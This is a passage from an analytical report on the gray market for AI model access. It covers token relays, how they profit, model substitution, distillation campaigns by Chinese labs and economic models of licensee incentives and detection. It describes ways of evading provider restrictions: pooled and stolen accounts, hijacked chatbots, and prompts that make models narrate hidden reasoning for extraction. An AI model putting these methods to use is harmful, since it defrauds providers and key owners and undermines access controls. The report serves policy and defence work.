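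The buyers are mostly people who write software. WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* describes academics and engineers at several Chinese technology companies who preferred Claude to domestic models for coding. Qian also lists students, hobbyists, businesses that route internal work through a relay, and developers who build the diverted model into their own products. Users of those products may not know that a relay is involved.

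Some unlicensed users are outside China, and some are not trying to get round a ban. Okta found smaller English-language services that take cryptocurrency and compete mainly on price. Kirk thinks some customers don't realise at first that they are breaking the provider's terms, because the sellers' websites look professional.

### Where the discount comes from

Providers bill by the token, a small piece of text. Chinese relays commonly charge one yuan (about 14 cents) for tokens that cost a dollar from the provider, a discount of roughly 86%. Qian puts the usual discount at 70–90%, and Okta's *Free tokens for sale* describes a service that charges 5–15% of the official price.

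Some offers look even cheaper. Matt Lenhard investigated the trade for Vectoral, relying mainly on a Chinese forum thread. The blogger skybrian, who quotes his findings, reproduces an offer of $3,333 in credit for 425 yuan, less than 2% of face value. But the credit can be spent only at the relay, whose operator decides how fast it is used up.

The restriction pushes prices up. In 2025 a genuine Claude Pro account cost 199 yuan (about $27) a month on Taobao, when Anthropic charged $20. A reseller who paid full price for tokens and sold them at a tenth of that price would soon go bankrupt, so someone else must be covering the difference.

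| Source of the margin | Who bears the cost | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Free credits | The cloud platform or provider | Documented: one service explains it on its own website |
| Pooled subscriptions | The provider | Sellers describe it and common relay software supports it, but nobody has measured it |
| Stolen keys | The key's owner | Documented in individual thefts, with an unknown share of the trade |
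| Stolen cards and reversed payments | The cardholder, bank or provider | Alleged by people who follow the trade, with an unknown share |
| A cheaper model under a false name | The customer | Test evidence from three relays, but not at a discount |
| Resale of customers' prompts and answers | The customer | Alleged |

Free credits are the best-documented route. The service that charges 5–15% tells customers that it collects accounts with promotional credit, such as the $100 that Amazon's cloud gave new users in July 2026, and routes their requests through them. If it buys such an account for $5 and sells the credit at a tenth of the official price, it takes in $10 and keeps $5, while Amazon covers the cost of the usage. Another service attributes its low prices to startup programmes, which offer much larger credits, up to $350,000 from Google for AI startups and up to $100,000 from Anthropic.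 Okta found a sample answer on that service's website in a format that pointed to Google's cloud, but the answers it received in its own test were not in that format.

Both businesses were small. The first had 881 users, according to a count exposed by a configuration error, and the second had nearly 970, according to The Hacker News.

Okta also counted more than 105,000 automated attempts to sign up for free trials at one company, from just 251 internet addresses. The company made AI video, so the figure is weak evidence about relays for Claude or GPT. Okta's two accounts also disagree on the dates. The technical report dates the attempts from June 2023 to July 2026, while Kirk's summary puts them all in a single month of 2026. The longer period is 37 months, so the monthly rate is uncertain by a factor of 37.

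Relays can profit by pooling subscriptions because a subscription can cost far less than the same usage through the API. Anthropic sells a plan for $200 a month, and a pseudonymous blogger, gogoduck912, estimates that the usage it allows would cost thousands of dollars through the API. If the figure were $2,000, a relay could split the plan among several customers at a fifth of the API price and collect $400, twice what it paid. Of the first 10,867 relays that the security company Team Cymru confirmed, 9,456 run software whose latest version can convert subscriptions into API access. That makes pooling easy, but doesn't show how many operators do it.

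Fraud cuts the operator's costs the most. Lenhard's list includes stolen cards and chargebacks, in which the buyer uses the service and then has the bank reverse the payment. It also includes customer-service chatbots with weak guardrails, which relays can use to answer other people's requests at the chatbot owner's expense. Willison (2026) writes in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* that this has made him even more cautious about putting his own AI applications online.

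As Unit 42 points out, operators can't profit from reselling tokens bought at full price. It infers that many of them therefore turn to stolen credentials, but operators can also get tokens below full price without theft, through free credits and pooled plans. As an incident-response team, Unit 42 sees only the thefts. Qian says it is difficult to verify the share of stolen cards relative to milder methods, and nothing published since has settled the question.

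The most disputed source of income is the sale of logs. A relay can record every prompt and answer that passes through it, and records of professional programmers using a strong model would make good training data. Several Chinese developers told Qian or wrote publicly that relays use cheap tokens to attract customers and make their profit from the logs. She also found datasets of Claude's reasoning, of unclear origin, on the public site Hugging Face. None of this proves that relays sell logs, and Qian describes systematic resale as unverified. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* repeats the claim as fact, which goes further than her evidence.

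The real discount can also be smaller than advertised. Providers charge much less for text that an account has recently sent, because they keep a processed copy in a cache. A relay that moves a customer from account to account loses the cached copy, and the customer pays the full rate for the same text again. Qian thinks some operators inflate usage deliberately, but an outsider can't easily tell deliberate inflation from a side effect of rotating accounts.

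### Do customers get the model they paid for?

The CISPA researchers tested three of their 17 relays between September and December 2025, choosing popular ones that sold a wide range of models. At each relay they requested eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, for 24 combinations in total, and tried to identify which model answered. Their main method was fingerprinting, in which they sent a set of chosen questions and looked for the known model whose answers were most similar.

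In 11 of the 24 cases, the closest match wasn't the advertised model. Two relays sold a "GPT-5" whose answers resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model that costs far less to run. The fingerprinting method seems fairly reliable. The researchers tested it on six services they set up, three of which served the model they advertised. It wrongly flagged those services 3% of the time and missed a substitution in the others 5% of the time.

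Four of the 11 mismatches don't look like swaps for a cheaper model, because the answers matched a newer or larger model than the customer had ordered, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. Careless routing could explain these as easily as fraud, and Zhang and colleagues say their evidence doesn't establish what the operators intended.

In the researchers' most quoted result, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% on medical exam questions through the official service and about 37% through relays. The relays probably hadn't substituted another model, because the fingerprint matched the correct one at all three relays where the researchers ran the exam. The researchers suspect that the relays had switched off or reduced the model's "thinking", the text it works through before it answers, to save money. Customers still get far worse answers, and a check on the model's identity wouldn't reveal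 the change. Qian presents the result as evidence of model swapping and describes the study as an audit of 17 relays, without separating out the three that took the exam.

The audit doesn't explain cheap Claude access either. It covered no Claude models, and in the three examples of substitution that the researchers priced, the relays charged the official rate or more, in one case about seven times as much, for what looked like another model. A relay could still fund a discount by serving a cheaper model. Across the 24 combinations, price didn't predict how much accuracy the customer lost, though the sample is too small to rule out a connection.

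### Distillation through diverted accounts

A company that wants to distil a rival's model needs many of that model's answers, which the rival's terms forbid it to collect. It therefore has reason to spread its requests across accounts in other names, which relays already sell to other customers.

In February 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 accounts, to three Chinese laboratories. *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* lists more than 13 million exchanges for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot AI and 150,000, or about 1% of the total, for DeepSeek, the best known of the three. The exchanges attributed to DeepSeek targeted Claude's reasoning, while those attributed to the other two mostly targeted its ability to write code and use software tools.

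Anthropic based the count on its own logs and its own judgement of who was behind each account. The count covers only what Anthropic detected, and an exchange can be a single question or a long block of code. Critics accused the company of wanting tighter regulation of its Chinese competitors, and of hypocrisy, since AI developers train their own models on copyrighted work. These complaints are about whether distillation is objectionable and give no reason to think the numbers are wrong.

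Qian raises a more useful objection. She argues that the relays already existed and had a much larger clientele of ordinary users. Anthropic, in its announcement, and the White House, in an April 2026 memo that mentioned "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", treat them as something the laboratories built to extract data. Anthropic's findings fit Qian's account, since the biggest network it described mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. Some of the accounts Anthropic counted may therefore have served ordinary programmers too. If the rumours about log sales are true, a laboratory could also buy Claude's answers without sending Claude any requests.

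On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA made broader allegations in a joint advisory. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* describe the allegations against each company.

| Company | Allegation |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Organised campaigns since late 2024 against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models |
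| Moonshot AI | Millions of exchanges from mid-2025, with 18 US models targeted in all, including Fable 5 |
| Alibaba | Distillation of Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Extraction of reasoning text and training data, and attempts to manipulate the coding tool Claude Code |
| StepFun | Extraction of reasoning and coding abilities in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.AI | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

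The agencies say that the companies reached the models through fraudulent accounts, cloud platforms, and relays and aggregators that strip out identifying data, and that software switched to another route when a provider blocked one. Some prompts asked a model to imagine and narrate the reasoning behind an answer it had just given. Providers often hide that reasoning, which is valuable for training because it shows the steps as well as the result.

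The agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. Establishing that would require knowing how good the Chinese models would have been without distillation, which a count of queries can't show. The agencies also say that DeepSeek's famous $5.6 million training cost leaves out what it spent on data obtained through distillation. This narrower claim is easier to believe, since a training budget can exclude data costs however the company got the data.

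The agencies write that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", a weaker claim than CyberScoop's paraphrase that political leaders tacitly encouraged them. They also accept that distillation is common and often legitimate. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment.

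The advisory is more specific than Anthropic's announcement but may not be independent of it. The agencies probably relied partly on data from the US providers, so the agreement between the advisory and the announcement on DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax is weaker evidence than it seems. The Hacker News cites a Reuters report that Chinese military researchers used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train domestic systems.

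### What the counts of relays measure

Team Cymru has published the largest count of relay servers. It searched eight days of internet scanning data and confirmed 10,867, and the count later grew to more than 80,000. The servers were on 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them. The increase may partly reflect a longer search, so it doesn't show that the trade grew sevenfold.

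The company also examined traffic to one cluster of 304 relays on rented servers in the United States. Over eight days in late August 2026, more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to the cluster, sent it about 14 terabytes and received more than seven. This is the strongest evidence that people in China use such relays heavily. The number of users could be higher or lower than the number of addresses, though, because an office of 200 people can share one address and a single phone can use several in a day.

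Seventeen relays sent traffic directly to Anthropic's API, uploading about 81 gigabytes and downloading 1.4, a ratio of 58 to 1. The researchers said this could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, but they couldn't confirm distillation because they couldn't read the prompts or answers. Ordinary programming could also explain the imbalance, because coding tools often resend the conversation so far and the relevant files at every step. Someone collecting answers to train a model would, if anything, want a higher share of output.

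The number of relays doesn't show how many people use them or how much harm they cause. One service that Okta found had 881 users, while the cluster averaged about 13 Chinese addresses per relay, and some Chinese developers run a private relay for themselves because they don't trust the commercial ones. Multiplying the 80,000 relays by any of these figures wouldn't give a meaningful estimate of users. The total also doesn't distinguish a relay used by students from one that a laboratory uses to copy Claude.

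Zhang and colleagues provide something closer to a usage rate, though for a small population. Among papers accepted at two leading AI conferences in 2024, they found 92 projects whose public code called a commercial language model, and 21 of these (23%) contained a relay address. Searching for the same addresses elsewhere brought the total to 187 papers, most of whose authors worked in China or other places with restricted access. Researchers who publish their code aren't typical customers, and the count misses any who removed the address before publication. Still, if almost a quarter of such projects used a relay, the practice was already routine among academics before Anthropic tightened its ownership rule in 2025.

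For *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026), Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, surveyed 100 relay services and found that 40% accepted cryptocurrency, mostly in stablecoins, whose value follows an ordinary currency. The survey counts small and large relays equally, so the figure doesn't show what share of sales is paid for this way. Chainalysis also found that payments from wallets it suspects are linked to China rose in the days after US companies released new models. It says the data can't confirm why, though eagerness to try the new models is an obvious possible cause. Its description of the trade as a way around US export controls is misleading, because the restrictions on Claude that these customers evade are mainly Anthropic's own.

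The blogger gogoduck912 puts the annual revenue of OpenRouter, a legitimate aggregator, at $50 million and guesses that the whole trade in diverted access is plausibly worth ten times that. No published survey of the trade offers a firmer estimate.

All these counts concern access to models that the provider sells openly elsewhere, and no gated model appears among the targets in press accounts of the September advisory. Qian argues that a terrorist could use the same methods as a developer in a barred country. She is right about public models, and the relay would hide the terrorist from investigators, although the model's usual safeguards would still apply. Gated models are harder to supply because nobody can register approved accounts in bulk. Like the Discord group, a seller would need credentials from somebody who had passed the vetting.

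Such sales would also be much harder to count. Researchers can find a relay with thousands of customers because it has to advertise, but a person with one working login to a gated model has good reason to keep quiet. The only group known to have gained access to Mythos Preview came to public attention because its members showed a reporter what they could do.

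## When does a licensee gain from policing diversion?

A licensee that sells its access makes money now but risks losing the licence later. Whether selling is profitable depends mostly on how much the licence is worth to the licensee and how often the provider catches sellers. Economists have studied similar choices in crime, product quality and accidents. Most of their results apply to AI access, but some of their assumptions fail for the kind of company that runs a relay.

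### The basic condition

Suppose a licensee earns R dollars a month more with its licence than it would with the best model it could legally use without it. This difference is the licence rent. The licensee could earn a further G dollars a month by selling access on the side. Each month there is a probability p that the provider catches it, collects a fine F and revokes the licence for good.

Revocation costs the licensee its rent from the following month onwards. If a dollar next month is worth δ dollars today (δ, the discount factor, is slightly below 1), the lost rent is worth δR + δ²R + δ³R and so on, which adds up to δR/(1−δ). A licensee that cares only about money therefore refrains from selling when

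G ≤ p[F + δR/(1−δ)]

The condition is the same whether the licensee plans to sell for one month or for as long as it can, because it faces the same gamble every month.

If, for illustration, G = $20,000, R = $50,000, δ = 0.99 and there is no fine, the future rent is worth $4.95 million. With a 2% monthly chance of detection, the expected loss from selling is $99,000, about five times the $20,000 gain, so the licensee doesn't sell. With a 0.2% chance, the expected loss is only $9,900 and selling pays. The break-even chance is about 0.4% a month. Over five years, a provider would catch about 70% of persistent sellers at the 2% monthly rate and about 11% at the 0.2% rate.

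The answer also depends on how long the licensee expects the licence to stay valuable. δ can include the chance that the licence lapses or loses its value, for instance if a public model catches up. If that lowers δ to 0.9, the future rent is worth $450,000 and the expected loss at p = 2% falls to $9,000, so the same licensee now sells. This is a concern for gated models because their lead over public ones may last only months.

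Providers don't publish the data needed to estimate p or R, so the condition is better for comparing licensees or rules than for predicting what a particular company will do. It also leaves out motives other than money. The person whose credentials gave a Discord group access to Mythos Preview reportedly acted out of curiosity, and G would have to include the value they placed on satisfying it.

### Detection, punishment and the value of a licence

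A risk-neutral licensee cares only about the product of p and the penalty. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, pointed out that this makes rare but severe punishment look attractive, because halving the chance of conviction and doubling the fine leaves the expected punishment unchanged and saves the state money on police and courts.

Becker also reported estimates for seven serious US crimes, in which the chance of conviction usually had a larger effect than the severity of the sentence. In his model, this means the offenders liked taking risks. Companies might respond more to detection for a different reason, because raising a fine beyond what a company can pay has no further effect on it.

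Where F is zero, as in the example, the licence rent is the licensee's only incentive to police diversion. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, studied how rents create a similar incentive in ordinary markets, asking why a firm would supply the quality it promised if no court could make it. Their answer is that a firm loses the future business of customers it cheats, but this deters cheating only if that business is profitable. At a perfectly competitive price an honest firm earns no surplus, so it loses nothing by cheating. Customers therefore have to pay a premium, which the firm would lose if it cheated them. Klein and Leffler quote Adam Smith, who thought that goldsmiths and jewellers earned high wages because people entrusted them with precious metals.

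If p = 1 and F = 0, the condition for licensees is the same as Klein and Leffler's. They assume that every customer hears of the cheating by the next period and that the cheat can't start again in the same industry under a new name. Neither assumption holds for relays selling ordinary models. Their operators lose accounts all the time and replace them within hours, so any one account is worth about what its replacement costs, and an account bought for $5 serves as a bond of about $5.

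A gated licence is a better bond because a company that loses it can't easily pass the identity check again under another name. The bond is stronger still if the company has built products or trained staff around the model, since it can't recover those investments. But it weakens when another provider offers something equivalent. A security firm that lost access to OpenAI's restricted models and got Anthropic's a month later would lose little more than a month of the extra profit that access brings, unless the two providers shared information about the firm.

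### Companies with nothing to lose

A shell company that exists to resell access has no legitimate use for the model, so R = 0. It also has no assets to pay a fine with, so F is effectively zero whatever the contract states. The right side of the condition is then zero, and the company will sell access even if the provider is certain to catch it eventually.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed parties that can cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, so raising the penalty above $30,000 makes no difference. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, argue for separating these parties from those who escape detection, since earlier writers often treated them together. The remedies differ because a higher fine can make up for rare detection only if the offender has the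 money to pay it. A shell company registered under a false owner is both hard to find and unable to pay.

A forfeitable deposit avoids the second problem because the licensee pays before it can do any harm. The shell refrains from selling only if G ≤ pD, where D is the deposit. With the same illustrative gain of $20,000 a month, D must be at least $1 million if p = 2% and at least $10 million if p = 0.2%.

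| Illustrative licensee, with G = $20,000 a month | p | What it stands to lose | Expected loss | Does selling pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established firm, R = $50,000, δ = 0.99 | 2% | $4.95 million | $99,000 | No |
| The same firm, with weaker detection | 0.2% | $4.95 million | $9,900 | Yes |
| The same firm, with a short-lived licence (δ = 0.9) | 2% | $450,000 | $9,000 | Yes |
| Shell company without a deposit | 2% | Nothing | $0 | Yes |
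| Shell company with a $1 million deposit | 2% | $1 million | $20,000 | It breaks even |

Few small licensees could put up a $1 million deposit. A provider can reduce the deposit by limiting how much a new licensee may use the model, since a licensee can't sell more than it gets. If a usage cap held the gain from resale to $2,000 a month, a deposit of $100,000 would be enough at p = 2%. The provider could raise the cap as it got to know the licensee better. A cap works less well for a gated model, where one evening's use could be worth a great deal to the wrong buyer.

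Deposits also keep out honest people. They work much like the rules Shavell (2005) examines in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, which let only parties with enough assets engage in a risky activity. Such a rule excludes the parties with the weakest reason to be careful, but some of them would have done more good than harm, so the best requirement in his model is always lower than the full harm a party could cause. Deposits for model access would probably hurt small security firms, universities and volunteers who maintain open-source software. If money costs a firm 1% a month and the deposit earns no interest, locking up $1 million costs it $10,000 a month, which could exceed its whole licence rent. Paying interest on the deposit would remove most of that cost, but the firm would still have to raise the money.

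Compulsory insurance is a common alternative. In one of Shavell's examples, a person with $100,000 has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, the person expects to pay only $1,000. A policy covering $500,000 has a premium of $5,000, which is closer to the expected harm of $10,000. Insurance improves care if the insurer can observe the customer's precautions and set the premium accordingly, but otherwise it tends to reduce care. An insurer could check that a firm uses hardware keys, but would struggle to check that no employee runs a friend's requests. Insurers also don't normally cover deliberate wrongdoing, so insurance suits careless licensees better than shell companies.

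Wrongful revocation weakens all these incentives. If a provider each month wrongly cuts off 0.5% of honest licensees while catching 2% of sellers, staying honest lowers a licensee's monthly risk of losing the licence by only 1.5 percentage points. The licence is also worth less, because even an honest holder may lose it. For the established firm in the example, the expected loss from selling then falls from $99,000 to about $50,000. A provider that kept forfeited deposits would also profit from its own mistakes, so a neutral third party would be a better judge.

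### Careless leaks

Most licensees will never think of selling access, but any of them can lose a key. A licensee takes a precaution if it costs less than it saves the licensee in expected losses.

Suppose managing access keys and checking staff costs a licensee $10,000 a month and cuts the monthly chance of a leak from 1% to 0.2%. The licensee would lose $4.95 million in future rent if the provider traced a leak to it and revoked its licence. If the provider traces half of all leaks, the precautions save the licensee an expected $19,800 a month, so it pays for them. If the provider traces a tenth, they save an expected $3,960, so it doesn't. Yet if each leak caused $50 million of damage to other people, the same precautions would be worth $400,000 a month to society.

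Limited assets widen this gap. In Shavell's 1986 model, a party that must pay for any harm it causes (strict liability) takes no care if its assets are low enough, and more care as its assets rise. It has a stronger incentive to take care under a negligence rule, where it pays only if it failed to take proper care, because proper care then removes the liability entirely instead of only making it less likely.

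With the same precautions and certain tracing, a small consultancy with $1.2 million in assets and no licence rent would take the precautions under negligence but not under strict liability. Under strict liability, they lower its chance of losing everything by 0.8 percentage points, which is worth $9,600 a month, less than they cost. Under negligence, they remove a 1% chance of losing everything, which is worth $12,000 a month, more than they cost.

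OpenAI's terms for vetted security users are closer to strict liability, since the customer is responsible for whatever happens under its credentials. A rule that excused customers who followed a published list of precautions might therefore lead poorer customers to take more care. The provider would have to write a good list and check that customers followed it. The provider would also give up some control over who takes part, because a licensee excused from paying for leaks has less reason to ask whether it needs the access at all.

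### Why a company may prefer not to look

An employer can reduce diversion by its staff through preventive measures or policing measures, a distinction drawn in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997). Preventive measures make misconduct harder or less rewarding without changing the chance that the authorities find out. Policing measures, such as monitoring, investigating and reporting, make punishment of the employee more likely. They can also lead the authorities to the employer, which under strict liability has to pay for what its employee did.

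A company that must pay the full penalty for any violation it discovers may be better off not discovering it. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) is the standard reference for this problem.

Suppose that employees leak access in 1% of months and the provider traces a tenth of the leaks. With $4.95 million at stake, the employer's expected loss is $4,950 a month. Logging who uses the model for what would halve the number of leaks, because employees would know about the logs. But the logs would also reveal 80% of the remaining leaks, and the contract obliges the employer to report the leaks it discovers. Its expected loss would rise to $19,800 a month, before the cost of the logs, so a rational employer would not keep them.

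Security keys prevent leaks without recording anything incriminating, so they don't create this problem. OpenAI's contract leaves internal logging up to the customer, even though logging is the precaution that strict responsibility is most likely to discourage.

Arlen and Kraakman favour a high penalty with a reduction for companies that monitor themselves and report what they find. The reduced penalty would still be substantial, so that companies considered the cost of misconduct when deciding how much risky business to do. If the logs in the example cost $2,000 a month, the employer would install them once the penalty for a leak it found and reported fell below about $740,000. A provider could reduce the penalty to that level by suspending the licence for about 16 months instead of revoking it permanently. The reduction has to be large. The US federal sentencing guidelines already offered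 companies lower penalties for good conduct, but Arlen and Kraakman judged that they didn't give companies adequate incentives to monitor, investigate and report.

Law firms, accountants and similar businesses may respond especially badly to all-or-nothing penalties. Hamdani and Klement argue that harsh penalties on the whole firm can discourage monitoring within it, even though many might have expected the threat of ruin to make such firms watch their members closely after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed. Penalising only the firm also leaves the employee with too little to lose, because a worker who sells a login risks a job even when the employer could lose a licence worth millions. Arlen (2012) concludes in *Corporate Criminal Liability* that the state generally needs to hold both the individual and the company liable.

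### What a confession should cost

Once a company has found a leak, it has to decide whether to tell the provider. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, consider a risk-neutral offender who incurs a sanction s with probability p if they keep quiet. The offender will report themselves when the reduced sanction r for doing so is no more than ps.

If the provider has a 10% chance of tracing an unreported leak, and revocation would cost the licensee $4.95 million, the licensee reports when doing so costs at most $495,000, which is equivalent to a suspension of about ten months. Setting the penalty for reporting at exactly that level doesn't weaken deterrence, because the offender's expected penalty is unchanged. Kaplow and Shavell note that the argument also works when an act causes harm only some of the time, which makes it applicable to carelessness.

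The main benefit in their model is that the authority no longer has to investigate those who confess. For a gated AI model, that saving would probably be small, since most licensees aren't leaking and the provider still has to watch them. Speed is a better reason for leniency, because a leaked login stays in use until somebody closes it, and a report on the first day can prevent most of the damage. That could justify setting r below ps for prompt reports, even if it weakened deterrence somewhat. Licensees that sold access shouldn't get the discount, or they could sell, confess and keep any proceeds above the reduced penalty.

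OpenAI's published terms don't offer its vetted customers a lighter penalty for reporting a leak. The company may well be lenient in practice, but that can't influence customers who don't know about it.

### Distributors paid by volume

In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct they could prevent but neither commit nor mainly benefit from. His examples are accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud, and employers who hire illegal immigrants.

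A distributor on commission fits this description only partly, because it earns money from diverted sales. If a suspicious customer spends $300,000 a month and the distributor keeps 10%, turning the customer away costs the distributor $30,000 a month. If the provider would only close the customer's account on discovering the diversion, the distributor loses nothing by waiting, because turning the customer away would have lost it the same commission. At p = 2%, the provider would have to threaten a penalty of $1.5 million to change the distributor's decision.

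The provider could threaten to end the whole distribution contract, which would be a much larger loss for most resellers. This threat is believable to a small reseller but not to Amazon, because the provider would lose a large part of its own sales by carrying it out. Smaller penalties that the provider would actually impose are likely to work better, such as making the reseller return a year's commission on any customer that turns out to be a front. Holding back part of the commission until an account has a clean record would have a similar effect, and the provider wouldn't have to recover the money later.

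*Private Monitoring of Gatekeepers*, a law article on US immigration enforcement, describes how efforts to get employers to confirm their workers' immigration status have chronically failed. The parallel isn't exact, but an employer who wants cheap labour and a reseller who wants volume both profit from people they should turn away. The article proposes giving informants, victims and even the targeted wrongdoers a reason to monitor the gatekeepers. For model access, that might mean paying a reseller's employees or rivals for evidence that the reseller knowingly supplied relays.

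Regulators increasingly make companies inspect and discipline their business partners, according to *The New Gatekeepers*, a study of private firms as enforcers. Such companies must write inspection rights into their contracts and act on violations. The study warns that a badly designed system gives the enforcing company unaccountable power. A cloud platform that must exclude suspicious customers but doesn't have to explain its decisions would be a clear example.

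### When a provider tolerates sharing

Providers can be tempted too. How much a provider gains from policing depends partly on who pays for the diverted use.

If a relay buys $100,000 of tokens a month at full price and serving them costs the provider $40,000, banning the relay costs the provider $60,000 a month in profit. If the relay's customers do $500,000 of harm but only $25,000 of that falls on the provider, through lost sales or damage to its reputation, the provider is better off leaving the relay alone. A relay that pools subscriptions can instead lose the provider money. If a $200 subscription supports usage that costs the provider $800, the provider loses $600 on each account, so it has a strong reason to look for such accounts. Providers should therefore be most eager to stop the cheapest relays, even where a relay that pays full price supplies more dangerous customers.

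Sharing can also help a seller indirectly. In *Shared Information Goods*, Bakos, Brynjolfsson and Lichtman (1999) studied software and music shared with family or friends, and found that sharing markedly increases the seller's profit under certain circumstances. In their analysis, sharing's effect on demand matters more than cheaper distribution.

Sharing can raise a seller's revenue by evening out the differences between buyers. In a small example, Anna would pay $12 for a program and her brother Ben $4, while Carla would pay $10 and her brother Dan $6. A seller that has to charge everyone the same price does best at $10, with two sales and $20 in revenue. If each pair pools its money to share one copy, each pair would pay $16, and the seller earns $32. When only some people share, sharing can instead widen the differences between buyers and reduce revenue. With four people who would each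 pay $10, the seller earns $40 without sharing. If two of them share a copy, the seller does best by keeping the price at $10, and earns only $30. Bakos and colleagues likewise find that sharing can markedly reduce profit, even where it makes distribution cheaper. *Buying, Sharing and Renting Information Goods* (Varian, 2000) also concludes that a producer generally sells fewer copies at a higher price when customers share, and that profit can go either way.

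Netflix tested this on a large scale. Its terms limited an account to one household, but it let people share passwords for more than a decade. It changed its policy after losing subscribers in early 2022 for the first time in ten years, according to MacRumors' *Netflix 'Completely Satisfied' With Pace of Password Sharing Crackdown* (2023). It then had about 222 million paying households and estimated that another 100 million households were using those accounts. By January 2023 it was telling shareholders that password sharing "undermines" its ability to invest, according to CBS News' *Netflix's password sharing crackdown could come by the end of March*.

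Netflix then began to block borrowers, who had to open their own accounts unless the subscriber paid a surcharge of $8 a month (Fortune, 2023). In *Netflix*, an April analyst's note for Morningstar, Macker (2023) was sceptical that the policy would significantly increase subscriber growth. By October, Netflix was on course to add more than 20 million customers in 2023, up from fewer than 9 million the year before, without a major rise in cancellations (Fortune, 2023). It finished the year with 260.28 million subscribers, having added 13.1 million in the last quarter (TheWrap, *Netflix Stock Jumps 8%*).

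The crackdown wasn't the only cause. Netflix had also introduced a cheaper plan with advertising, and it credited its programmes too. Even if all of the roughly 38 million accounts it gained after early 2022 had belonged to former borrowers, most of the 100 million borrowing households would not have opened their own. Still, the timing fits the theory. Tolerating sharing made sense while it helped Netflix spread, but less sense once growth had stopped and borrowers were the largest group it could still turn into customers.

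The closest parallel for AI providers is a shared subscription in a country where the provider sells openly. Some of the people sharing it would buy their own account if they had to. But the case for tolerance is weaker than it was for Netflix, because every request to a strong model uses expensive computing power, while one more viewer of an existing film costs little.

Banning a user in a barred country brings in no new sale, because the provider can't turn a programmer in Beijing into a paying customer without breaking its own rule. The provider would be motivated instead by the chance that a ban may save the cost of subsidised use or prevent distillation. The provider might even see some value in leaving individual users alone if it hoped to sell in China one day. This reasoning doesn't apply to a gated model, where the harm from one bad user could easily exceed anything the provider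 earned by tolerating sharing.

### When licensees report one another

Licensees sometimes hear about diversion before the provider does. For example, a security firm may notice that an unlicensed competitor has started offering work that only a gated model makes affordable. The firm has a commercial reason to report the competitor if the competitor is reducing its licence rent, the extra profit it earns because licences are scarce.

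Suppose ten firms hold licences and an unlicensed rival takes $50,000 of business a month from them, in equal shares. Each firm loses $60,000 a year. If gathering evidence and reporting the rival costs $20,000, and the report ends the rival's access for a year, a firm gains even if it acts alone. If a thousand licensees share the same total loss, each loses $600 a year, so none will spend $20,000 to report the rival.

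Even with ten firms, each would prefer that another paid the $20,000. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. If the firms decide independently and all follow the same strategy, then in equilibrium each reports just often enough to leave the others indifferent between reporting and waiting. With these numbers, the chance that nobody reports is about 30%, although a report would be worth three times its cost to every firm. If only two firms held licences and divided the same loss, the chance would be below 1%. The provider can solve this by covering the cost of the first useful report, so that firms no longer save money by waiting for somebody else.

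Scarcity has this effect only if the licence gives its holder a commercial advantage. A bank that uses Mythos to find flaws in its own software doesn't lose business when another bank gets unlicensed access. It does have reason to fear that an attacker will get access, or that an embarrassing leak will lead the provider to close the programme. But all the other members share these fears, and each can leave the reporting to someone else. Licensees of ordinary models have even less reason to report. A licensed user of Claude in London is no worse off when a student in Shanghai uses a relay, unless heavy demand slows the service.

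A report must also cut off access for long enough to be worth making. Reporting a relay that will have new accounts by the evening isn't worth $20,000 to anyone, but a competitor that loses a stolen login to a gated model may need months to find another. Firms that profit from scarcity also gain by opposing new licences and by accusing innocent competitors, so a provider that pays for reports needs to check them.

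Scarcity also raises the price that unlicensed users will pay. Suppose a provider makes its licences scarcer, which doubles the established firm's rent from $50,000 to $100,000 a month but increases what the firm could earn by selling access from $20,000 to $200,000. At p = 2%, the firm's expected loss from selling is now $198,000, so it would do slightly better by selling its access, which it previously had good reason to guard.

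## How can diversion be detected?

A provider can look for diversion when a customer applies, at each sign-in, and as requests arrive. It can also look later, by comparing accounts or buying access from resellers. Diversion through a relay that pools hundreds of accounts produces odd patterns of payment and use, but a friend who borrows one login for an evening may leave almost no trace.

Official US advice is mostly about large-scale diversion. In their September 2026 advisory on distillation by six Chinese companies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA advised US providers to take three steps immediately: detect suspicious prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour; subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers; and share intelligence with other providers, cloud platforms and aggregators (Manufacturing Business Technology, *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*).

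### Identity checks and security keys

A know-your-customer check compares what applicants claim with identity documents, company registers and sometimes a live image of their face. It can stop applicants who invent an identity or openly belong to a barred company. The provider runs the check itself or hires a firm such as Persona, but a cloud platform may be better placed to run it if the platform handles the customer's sign-in and payments.

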